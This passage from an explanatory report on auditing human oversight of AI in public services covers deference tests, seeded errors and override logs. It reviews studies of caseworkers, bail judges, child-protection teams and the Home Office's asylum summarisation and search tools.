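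Suppose Marsh records her own view of 200 files before seeing the score, and her final decisions agree with the score in 194 of them, or 97%. If her first view already matched the score in those 194 files, the high rate of agreement doesn't show that she deferred to it. If her first view matched in only 160, she switched to the score in 34 of the 40 files where she had disagreed, and the auditor needs to check only those 34. If the score was right in 30 of them, Marsh used it well. If it was right in 17, she gave up her own judgement 34 times without becoming more accurate.

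The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether this order of work is better than showing the output first, and notes that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to make an initial judgement before they see the AI's. The main drawback is the extra time, because Marsh must read every file in full without the software's help. The test may also make her judgement look better than it usually is, since an official who has to commit to a decision first probably reads more carefully than on an ordinary day.

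An official who must record a first judgement before seeing the AI's score can cheat by typing "refuse" every time and making the real decision later, or by getting the score from a colleague. Software that locks and timestamps the first entry helps a little. A better check is to compare the accuracy of the first entries with that of the final decisions, because placeholders will be wrong far more often than real first opinions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking the share of decisions with a recorded first judgement, but an office could reach 100% by entering only placeholders.

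### The same files with and without AI

AI can also change which parts of a file an official reads. If a summary draws her to the wage records, she may never reach page 31, and a test that hides the AI until she has finished reading won't detect this. The auditor can instead have two comparable groups of officials decide a random sample of closed cases, one group with the AI and one without. If both groups reach the same outcomes, the AI is making little difference. If the outcomes differ, the auditor can check which group was right.

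These trials take a lot of officials' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 93% accuracy, the auditor needs roughly 1,350 decisions in each group. At seven minutes a decision, the two groups together take about 315 hours, or nine full working weeks for one person, and establishing the right answers takes more time on top of that. The auditor needs somewhat fewer decisions if both groups are given the same files.

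An agency that wants a good result can choose easy files or its best staff for the AI group. The auditor can prevent this by assigning files and staff at random. Officials may still behave better than usual because they know they are in a trial, and the auditor can't prevent that.

### Seeded errors

The auditor can measure the detection rate much more quickly by placing wrong recommendations among the real ones. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists this as an option called "mystery shopping". Airports already test security staff this way. According to the EDPS, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and screeners immediately learn whether they caught each one.

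A test with 100 seeded errors gives only a rough answer, but that can be enough to tell whether the officials are helping. If they catch 30 of the errors, the detection rate is 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. Halving that uncertainty takes 400 errors. The auditor must also measure false overrides, because an official who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. In the careful office, 10 false overrides in 900 correct recommendations put the false override rate between about 0.4% and 1.8%. At the worst end of both ranges, the detection rate divided by the false override rate (d/f) is still about 12, enough to improve on a tool that is right 90% of the time. At the best end of both, it is about 90, too low to improve on a tool that is right 99% of the time.

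The frequency of seeded errors affects the result. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment, outside the public sector, on how reviewers respond to what they are told about a drafter's error rate. Some were told the true rate, 30%, and all 40 of their reviews included at least one lookup. Others were told it was 3%, and 29 of their 40 reviews included none. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure corrected it, so the misleading rate led to missed errors by stopping people from looking. An official who finds a seeded error in every tenth file will soon expect errors and start checking. But if the auditor seeds only one file in a hundred, he needs 10,000 files to collect 100 results. Marsh would take 33 weeks to get through that many, and an office of 20 people would take less than two weeks, so a realistic test will usually measure the office rather than the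 individual.

The result also depends on the kind of error planted. *Counting the Bandages* cites work suggesting that planted errors can overstate how many mistakes reviewers catch, probably because invented mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. An agency can inflate the figure by planting absurd errors, as can a supervisor who warns staff of the test. The auditor could instead copy real mistakes from successful appeals, such as a draft that gives no weight to a remark on page 31. The auditor can also find a past fault in the software and count how often officials overrode it in the affected cases.

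In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) recommends testing officials after repeated exposure to AI. He reports that people who had come to rely on AI became worse at detecting even obvious errors. Officials could therefore do much better on a test in the week after training than on one six months later.

Unlike the other tests, seeded errors can also harm a real person if an official accepts a false refusal and the letter goes out. The auditor therefore needs invented applicants or a reliable way to stop the letter.

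### What the logs can show

Time per case is easy to collect. A very short time can prove that an official did not read a file, as it did when Marsh was approving 60 applications an hour, but a longer time can't prove that the official read it, because the file may have been left open unread. A more useful check is whether the time varies with the length of the file. An official who reads the files will normally take longer over 40 pages than over four, so seven minutes for both is suspicious. This pattern is harder to fake, because the official would have to check the length of each file and adjust the time to match.

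An auditor can also easily measure differences between officials if the office allocates files at random. If 20 officials receive a similar mix of cases and override the tool at very different rates, their judgement is affecting outcomes. This is good evidence against replacement, but it also means that an applicant's chances depend on which official handles the case. If all 20 almost never override the tool, it may be very good, or a manager may have told them not to override it.

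Override rates from small samples are misleading. An official who handles 400 cases and has a true override rate of 4% will usually record anywhere between 8 and 24 overrides just by chance, so colleagues with 10 and 22 may be equally strict. The rates are also easy to manipulate. If a manager announces a target of 4%, officials will soon override 4% of cases, perhaps at random.

The auditor should trace each attempted override to the final decision, since a supervisor may have reversed it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while keeping its appearance. It recommends analysing afterwards whether reviewers could actually alter outcomes. An official who tried to override 40 drafts and succeeded with two is exercising judgement with very little authority, but a log that records only final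 decisions will make her look passive.

### Reasons

In its toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. But if only overrides need reasons, agreeing is quicker, as it is in the southern appeal office. Darapaneni and colleagues would require reasons for agreement as well. This takes perhaps a minute or two per case, plus the auditor's time to read the reasons.

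A good reason refers to something in the file that the AI's output left out. If Marsh writes that a medical letter describes damp in the child's bedroom, and the score's explanation doesn't mention damp, she has probably read the letter. If she writes "agree, evidence considered" 200 times, the auditor learns nothing about how she decided those cases. Reasons can also be sincere but incomplete. None of the federal judges who favoured the remorseful defendant mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

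Language models have made written reasons weaker evidence of who decided, because an official can now ask one for a specific, well-argued paragraph about a file she hasn't opened. The auditor can instead pick a few of the day's cases and ask her about them in person that afternoon, without letting her consult the screen. This would take only an hour a month, and she would find it hard to prepare without reading the files.

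## Do officials decide better with AI?

To find out whether applicants are better off since the council bought the software, someone has to compare the decisions Marsh makes using the score with those she makes without it, or with those the score would produce alone. An audit could show that her judgement still affects who gets a flat without showing whether applicants have benefited.

An official using AI can decide better than the official alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose Marsh decides 80% of applications correctly unaided, the software gets 90% right, and Marsh with the software gets 85% right. The software improves her decisions, but the council would get more applications right by using the software alone. A council that must keep an official by law will care more about the comparison with Marsh alone, while one that is considering automation will care more about the comparison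 with the software alone.

Green and Chen ran an online experiment in 2019 in which people predicted how criminal defendants would behave. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who did not, but much less accurately than the algorithm. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

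Many participants in the early studies were members of the public judging cases that had no consequences. Newer studies have tested working officials, and some have followed what happened after the decision. They found that whether AI improves decisions differs greatly between tasks and even between two judges in the same court, which makes the earlier average less useful.

### Forty-five questions about food assistance

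For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Bad advice from a caseworker may stop someone from applying, but a government eligibility worker, who usually has more training in the rules, decides the claim.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme, such as whether a pensioner may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The test was hard because the researchers based the questions on real mistakes by eligibility workers. The 31 caseworkers who worked without a chatbot scored 49%, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

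The other 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had picked the suggestions from real chatbot output, which let them control how often each caseworker's chatbot was right. Caseworkers with a poor chatbot (53% to 73% right) scored 57%. Those with a better one (80% to 93%) scored 73%, and those with a nearly perfect one (96% to 100%) scored 76%, which was 27 points higher than the unaided group.

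Anyone who had copied the best chatbots' answers would have scored at least 96%. The caseworkers scored about 20 points lower because they rejected good advice, and Gosciak and colleagues call the levelling-off in scores an "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot made no mistakes scored only 65%.

Caseworkers showed little discernment in which suggestions they rejected. Their opinions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience were only weakly related to their scores.

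For 35 of the questions, the researchers also had a plausible wrong suggestion to show, so they could compare how right and wrong advice affected answers to the same question. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Difficulty | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | How accurate the chatbot must be to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
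| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | Above 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | Above 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | Above 17% |

A chatbot helps if its right suggestions add more in total than its wrong ones take away. On easy questions, a right suggestion adds 10.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 45.3, so the chatbot must be right more than 45.3 / (45.3 + 10.4) = 81% of the time to help. On hard questions, wrong suggestions could lower the caseworkers' scores only slightly, so even a very inaccurate chatbot would have helped them.

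The top row is a rough estimate because only four of the 35 questions were easy. It still suggests that an office should worry most about the questions its staff could have answered without help. The experiment showed everyone a suggestion every time, so it didn't test whether caseworkers would know when to ask if they were told to consult the chatbot only when unsure.

The same figures show that the caseworkers added little to the chatbot. Across the 35 questions, they answered correctly after about 19% of wrong suggestions and incorrectly after about 27% of right ones. In the auditor's formula, their detection rate was lower than their false override rate. People with those rates improve on a tool only if it is wrong more often than right.

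The study's conditions were favourable, since nobody had to write a prompt and the researchers had chosen the most helpful correct suggestion for each question. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scored 76% on a subset that the researchers rewrote as open questions. Caseworkers took about as long per question with the suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds). More than a third of the participants failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because a busy office also has distractions.

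### One prompt a week

Caseworkers used an AI chatbot only occasionally in their ordinary work during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County. The pilot involved 61 caseworkers at six organisations, and Nava's chatbot was built into software they used to look up benefits. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it. These users sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time.

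A chatbot can't do much for a caseworker's accuracy if the caseworker asks it only one question a week, even if it is very good. Staff used the chatbot more where they had taken an active part in training and their organisation kept encouraging them. Use was also higher at offices that handle quick intake instead of following clients for months. The researchers could not establish whether the chatbot made the work less of a strain, because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey.

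Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for Nava, report a headline accuracy gain of 40% from the experiment with 125 caseworkers. This gain appears to be relative, since accuracy rose from 49% to about 69%, which is 20 percentage points, or about 40% of the starting score.

### Why Colorado's measures disagreed

In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues tested their question-drafting tool with eight unemployment adjudicators, who worked through a sample of 200 closed claims by people who, like Dana, had quit their jobs. The adjudicators used the tool in alternate weeks. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

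All eight adjudicators rated the tool as useful. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the agency's original questionnaires in 31%. But the adjudicators wrote no better questionnaires with the tool than without it, and it saved them an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance. The clearest change was that the questionnaires grew longer, from 3.8 questions to 4.3.

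The old questionnaires were a weak standard of comparison. When the reviewers compared them with questionnaires the adjudicators had written without AI during the trial, they preferred the new ones in 56% of cases and the old ones in 26%. If the agency had compared AI drafts only with its archive, it would have credited the tool with an improvement that its staff could make alone.

Magesh and colleagues offer three reasons why the unaided adjudicators did so well. The agency had chosen them, so they may have been better than average. They had no backlog and saw each claim on one clear screen. They may also have taken more care because researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these reasons, which have different consequences. If the screen made the difference, for example, the agency could buy a better one.

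The model's lead over the archive is also uncertain. It comes from only 90 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The adjudicators approved of the tool, but only half of them thought it saved time. On simple claims it quickly confirmed that there was little to ask, but on complex ones they spent as much time editing a draft as they had saved by not writing it. Their approval isn't evidence of better decisions either, because an official can reasonably like having a draft to start from even if her finished work is no better.

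Nothing suggests that they accepted the drafts blindly, since they sent 22% unchanged, discarded about 1% and edited the rest. The reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the raw ones, but the people in Colorado still did only about as well as they would have without the drafts. In Los Angeles, people did better with the AI than without it, but would have done better still by copying it.

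Two adjudicators were exceptions. They reported that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires the pair wrote with it. Their work was worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This is a reasonable basis for testing such tools on new staff, but the finding comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

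The trial covered only the fact-finding stage of a claim. Better questions might lead to fewer wrong refusals, but nobody measured that. The model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, because claimants' data could not leave the agency's own systems. A stronger model might have helped the experienced adjudicators too.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Researchers can measure success more clearly in bail decisions than with a questionnaire. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and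 released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A simple count of misconduct would have been unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested. The researchers therefore held the release rate fixed. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 83 with the lowest scores.

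Some of those 83 would be people the judge had jailed, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges had similar defendants. The researchers could therefore measure how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extrapolate to a judge who released everyone below a given score.

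On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. At the same release rate, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The other 10%, about six judges, made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm.

Those six judges would have been hard to identify from their files because they resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants whose records looked similar, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by monitoring override rates.

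The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges reported giving weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. They were more likely to attach conditions such as treatment or counselling, while the weaker judges more often set money bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race, and in practice relied too much on details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

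The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. The better judges showed no such pattern. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows the weaker judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points at its lowest.

This is strong evidence that an official can improve on a good tool and that most officials in this court did not. It does not show what the judges would have done without the algorithm. The judges also had little chance to gather information the tool lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. An official who can telephone Dana and ask about the night shift has more opportunity to improve on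 the tool.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who follows it can share the blame if things go wrong. Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the advice more often did little to improve safety.

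### A risk tool that did worse than the judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, reports the opposite result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants from their age and criminal record. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. A judge saw the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it.

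The tool did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, though it did change some of them. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when the recommendation was not shown and 76% when it was, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool.

Following the tool in every case would have produced worse results than leaving the judge alone, and so would following a language model. This only appears to contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues, who made a different comparison. Counts in an earlier version of the paper show that, in cases the judge decided without the tool, following it would have meant cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Many of the tool's errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

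Angelova and colleagues removed any such difference by holding the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested the ranking together with the threshold at which the formula calls for cash bail. A tool could rank people well and still do badly because somebody set that threshold too low. A court could correct this by changing the threshold, but it would need to replace a tool that ranks people badly. The Wisconsin result also comes from interim data on a single judge, who may have been one of the better ones.

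### Which families to visit

The most encouraging trial was in child protection. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and send an investigator in about 30% of cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave the teams a risk score for a random set of families over 17 months. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Workers could ignore it, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could look it up.

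The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose team had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, though this estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, and that result just meets the standard. The researchers had chosen the index's six components in advance but not how to combine them, so a second trial would be valuable.

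The teams achieved this without investigating more families or sending more investigators to children with high scores. An auditor who measured how closely the teams followed the score would have concluded that the score made no difference.

Grimon and Mills attribute the result to what the score leaves out. The score draws mainly on a family's past contact with the authorities and contains nothing about the new report that the team has met to discuss. Workers could already look up this history, but doing so took up their attention. Once the history was reduced to one number, the teams seem to have talked more about recent changes in the family, judging from their notes. The benefit was greatest in complicated cases.

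Nobody tested a group in which the score alone determined decisions, because the law and the practical risks ruled that out. The researchers instead estimated the results of such a rule and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than the rule would have. This is plausible, since the rule would send investigators to families with long records and might not send them after a first report of serious abuse. But this is an estimate from one county with strong training and group discussion, which may not be typical.

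### Does an official stop a biased tool?

An experiment with recruiters and bank staff in Italy and Germany suggests that people who can correct a tool's mistakes may not correct its prejudices, although these were private-sector decisions about jobs and loans. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, reports that participants followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced bias against one sex but did not remove the participants' own prejudices. A council that buys biased software therefore can't rely on Marsh to correct it, especially if she sees one application at a time and never the overall pattern.

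Officials may also add bias through the way they use advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, looked for "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and setting it aside when it doesn't. Dutch citizens showed this tendency, but a later group of 1,345 civil servants did not. The researchers suspect the civil servants were on their guard because they took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. In all three of their studies, people followed an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, which is some evidence that people don't defer more to machines. Even without such deference, a wrong suggestion can badly mislead people, as it did the caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues.

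Even a tool that does not take sex into account can affect men and women differently. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, found suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. This is a reason to test the decisions officials make with a tool as well as the tool itself.

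In the child protection trial, the score seems to have reduced a racial disparity. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. Only 170 Black children took part, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. A low score may have given workers a reason to question an assumption about a particular family. Explanations might do something similar, and *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a test of this in parole decisions.

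### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the studies disagree less than their headlines do.

| Study | Officials with AI compared with officials alone | Officials with AI compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues, best chatbots | Much better | Much worse |
| Magesh and colleagues | No clear difference | Better |
| Angelova and colleagues | Not tested | Worse for 90% of judges, better for 10% |
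| Ben-Michael and colleagues | No clear difference | Better |
| Grimon and Mills | Better | Probably better |

The results in the right-hand column mostly depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with. The Colorado reviewers preferred what adjudicators wrote alone to what the model wrote alone, and the Wisconsin judge was more accurate than the risk tool. The adjudicators and the judge kept their advantage when they used the AI. The Los Angeles caseworkers could answer half the questions correctly on their own, while their best chatbots answered nearly all of them correctly, so caseworkers who rejected those chatbots' answers were almost always wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues' average doesn't show this difference because it combines tasks where people were better than the AI with tasks where they were worse.

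The results in the middle column depend on whether the tool supplied something the official lacked. A caseworker who covers a dozen benefit programmes won't remember an obscure rule about medical deductions, but an experienced adjudicator already knows what to ask a man who quit after an argument with his manager. The child protection score contained little that workers couldn't find themselves, but it saved them the search. This suggests that an agency should buy tools for the parts of a case where its staff are slow or lack knowledge, which may not be the parts that are easiest to automate.

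Greater AI accuracy helps officials only as far as they can recognise it. In Los Angeles, moving from poor chatbots to fairly good ones raised caseworkers' scores by 16 points, but moving from fairly good to nearly perfect ones added only three. As models improve, the gap between caseworkers' scores and what they could score by copying the AI will widen unless they have a way to check which suggestions are sound. Accepting every suggestion would close the gap, but the AI would then be making the decisions.

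The best officials add most when they know something relevant that the software was never given. The better bail judges used a note about a defendant's mental health, and the social workers used a telephone call from the day before. In Dana's case, it would be her answer when somebody asks about the night shift. If an agency buys a good tool and then cuts the time for such conversations, its officials lose the main source of information they could add.

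Marsh's council could test all this on its own files by running the auditor's trial, in which officials decide closed cases again with and without the score. The officials should work at their normal pace, because people with no backlog may do better than usual. Testing the score alone would take very little extra work, because the software can process the same applications overnight.

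## What happens when AI only summarises files or selects cases?

Marsh's council can test its score because the software recommends an outcome, which can prove right or wrong. Much of the AI in public offices makes no recommendation and only shortens files, finds passages in the guidance or picks out cases for review. Agencies usually describe this as clerical help, but it can still take over part of an official's judgement, because she can only weigh the facts in front of her, apply the policy she has read and examine the cases that reach her.

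Omissions are especially hard to correct. An official who gets a draft refusal of Dana's claim can disagree with it. If she gets a two-page summary of the transcript that leaves out page 31, every sentence in it may be true, so nothing looks wrong. She could find the gap by reading the whole transcript, but the summary is meant to save her from doing that. An auditor would also have trouble, because without a recommendation there are no overrides to count, and a log of outcomes doesn't show whether the official read all 40 pages or only the summary.

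### The Home Office's two tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its officials rely mainly on a claimant's interview and information about her country to judge whether she has a well-founded fear of persecution. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more.

The ministry uses a language model for both parts of this job. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript into a short document. Asylum Policy Search is a chat window that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in each country. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, all asylum decision-makers had the search tool from July 2025 and all caseworkers had the summariser from April 2026. The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

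A search answer can mislead in the same way as a summary. An official who asks whether the police in some country prosecute gay men may get the accurate answer "rarely" and never read the paragraph on violence by families. The ministry designed the search tool so that officials still need to open the full note, which helps if they read beyond the passage they were looking for.

### What the pilot could detect

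The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of a summariser and a search tool in 2024. Sixty officials used the summariser for eight weeks, and 45 used it in a later eight-week round, with 15 officials working without it each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Officials who had a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In the search pilot, 50 officials with the tool logged 270 cases and 30 without it logged 214. The tool saved 37 minutes a case, about two thirds of it while officials were writing the decision. The officials reported all these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available.

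In the survey, 77% of users said a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. That last figure, which critics often quote, represents just six of the 26 officials who answered. The 5% who lacked confidence in the search tool were two people out of 39.

The evaluation also compared the quality of decisions. Reviewers found a similar proportion acceptable with and without each tool, and the ministry concluded that neither tool had improved or harmed quality. For the summariser, this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because specialists read every summary before any official used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without AI. The pilot therefore could not show how a bad summary affects a decision, and specialists do not screen summaries in the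 live service.

The 429 logged cases were also probably too few to reveal a difference in quality smaller than about 16 percentage points, and reviewers checked only a sample of them.

None of the officials interviewed thought that the summary had influenced their decisions. They could judge the influence of the facts it contained, but an official who never learned that a claimant had mentioned a threat to her sister can't report that the omission affected the decision.

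### Forty-five failures in 203

After the launch, the ministry checked only a sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and that 22% failed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, traces the figure to a freedom of information request on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. By that account, 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, and 30 of the 56 reviewed there failed.

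Some of the 45 may therefore have been false alarms. The 45 are 22% of the 203, and the 30 confirmed failures are about 15%. Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the specialists picked the 203 at random, the true rate of confirmed failures probably lies between 10% and 20%, and the bottom of that range is barely above the pilot's rate.

The comparison is also shaky because the definition of failure changed. In the pilot, a summary could fail because information was missing. According to Illingworth, the current marking form has five criteria, and a summary can fail on only two of them: whether it is useful for getting to know the case, and whether it is factually consistent. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score there doesn't count as a failure. The live test may therefore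 be stricter about usefulness but still pass summaries that omit important facts, which is the mistake an official is least able to see. The figures don't show that the tool got worse, but a failure rate of 15% or more by the ministry's own standard is bad enough without the comparison.

The claim that the ministry checked only 0.3% of summaries also needs caution, because the ministry has not disclosed how many it produced. The figure comes from dividing 203 checked summaries by an estimated 70,000 cases handled in those four months. If officials used the tool in only some cases, the checked share was higher. A random sample of 203 is about equally informative for 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so a low share doesn't make the failure rate unreliable. But it does mean that the checks protect almost nobody. If there were 70,000 summaries and 15% were unfit, officials received about 10,000 unfit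 summaries, and the specialists found 30 of them.

Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the minister responsible, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing had stopped.

Invented facts are easier to catch than missing ones. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes a Moroccan woman and her child who were refused on the basis of evidence that did not exist. A senior judge suggested that AI might have made it up, though nothing connects the case to either of the ministry's tools. The judge could check whether the evidence existed, but someone reading a summary has to go back to the interview to find out what was left out.

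### "An aid to case working"

The ministry says that trained officials decide and the tools only help them. In *Asylum*, a written reply to Parliament, Turley's predecessor Norris (2026) calls the summariser "an aid to case working" and says that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. Regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. A week earlier, Norris had given the pilot's figures in reply to an MP's question about error rates.

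If every official reads every transcript in full, a bad summary does limited harm. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. But a summary could also save time for officials who do read the full transcript. An official who read it weeks ago may need a reminder before she writes the decision, and users in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. She may also read faster when she knows what the claim is about. However, the pilot version gave no page references, so she couldn't use it to jump to the relevant passages, and some users said they saved little time for that reason. Logs of which documents officials opened, and for how long, would help establish whether they still read the transcripts in full.

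The system as a whole has not visibly sped up. Since April the ministry has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. The ministry had already cut its queue of undecided cases and may have had fewer to decide, so these figures don't show that the tools slow anyone down.

The quality checks are a weak safeguard. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that only 54% of asylum decisions met the ministry's standard in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. Senior caseworkers who reviewed the specialists' assessments of decisions found only 38% satisfactory, and some offices skipped these reviews. Results were worse the year before, when both phases of the summariser pilot took place. If the people who compared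 decisions in the pilot were no more reliable than the specialists, their finding of no difference is very weak evidence.

Tuckett's inspectors also found interviews in which officials asked claimants to limit their answers or did not explore important facts. A summariser can't recover facts that never came up in the interview, and readers of a tidy summary may not notice how much the interview missed.

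The inspectorate has not yet examined the tools closely. Tuckett said the use of AI in asylum casework was "in its infancy", and the inspection ended in December 2025, four months before the summariser went live. Open Rights Group wants the inspectorate to investigate both tools. The ministry plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. Outsiders have limited means of checking them. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO's June ruling on a freedom of information complaint, allowed the ministry to withhold material about its evaluation of the pilots.

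### The lawyers' objections

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion by three barristers, whom Electronic Immigration Network names as Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They start from the official's duty to look at all the material facts. Both tools write new text instead of pointing to the old, and may filter out a fact that the law requires the official to consider. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* draws several conclusions from this:

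- The ministry has a heightened *Tameside* duty to find out how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions.
- An official who relies on a summary at the expense of the transcript risks acting irrationally, because the process is at fault even if someone could defend the result.
- Where a claimant fears torture, using the tools without proper safeguards would probably breach the duty of rigorous assessment under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

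The barristers also think the ministry probably acts unlawfully by not telling claimants about the AI, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. The claimant is best placed to notice a missing fact because she knows what she said. She can correct the record of her interview but never sees the summary of it, which the ministry could send her along with the record.

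The opinion is not a ruling, and a campaign group commissioned it. The barristers worked from public information before the summariser's launch and complained, among other things, that they could find no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the original material. Norris has since told Parliament that officials must do so. The opinion also cites the two survey respondents who lacked confidence as evidence that the search tool is inaccurate, but their answers are not enough to support that conclusion.

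Nobody has shown that a summary changed the outcome of any asylum decision. A summary that failed the check may have done no harm if the official read the transcript carefully, and one that passed may still have led an official to refuse somebody refugee status. The ministry could learn a good deal by giving the files behind the 45 failed summaries to other officials, without any summary, and comparing the outcomes. Reading the 45 transcripts would take about 54 hours at the pace recorded in the pilot without AI help.

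### Choosing whom to check

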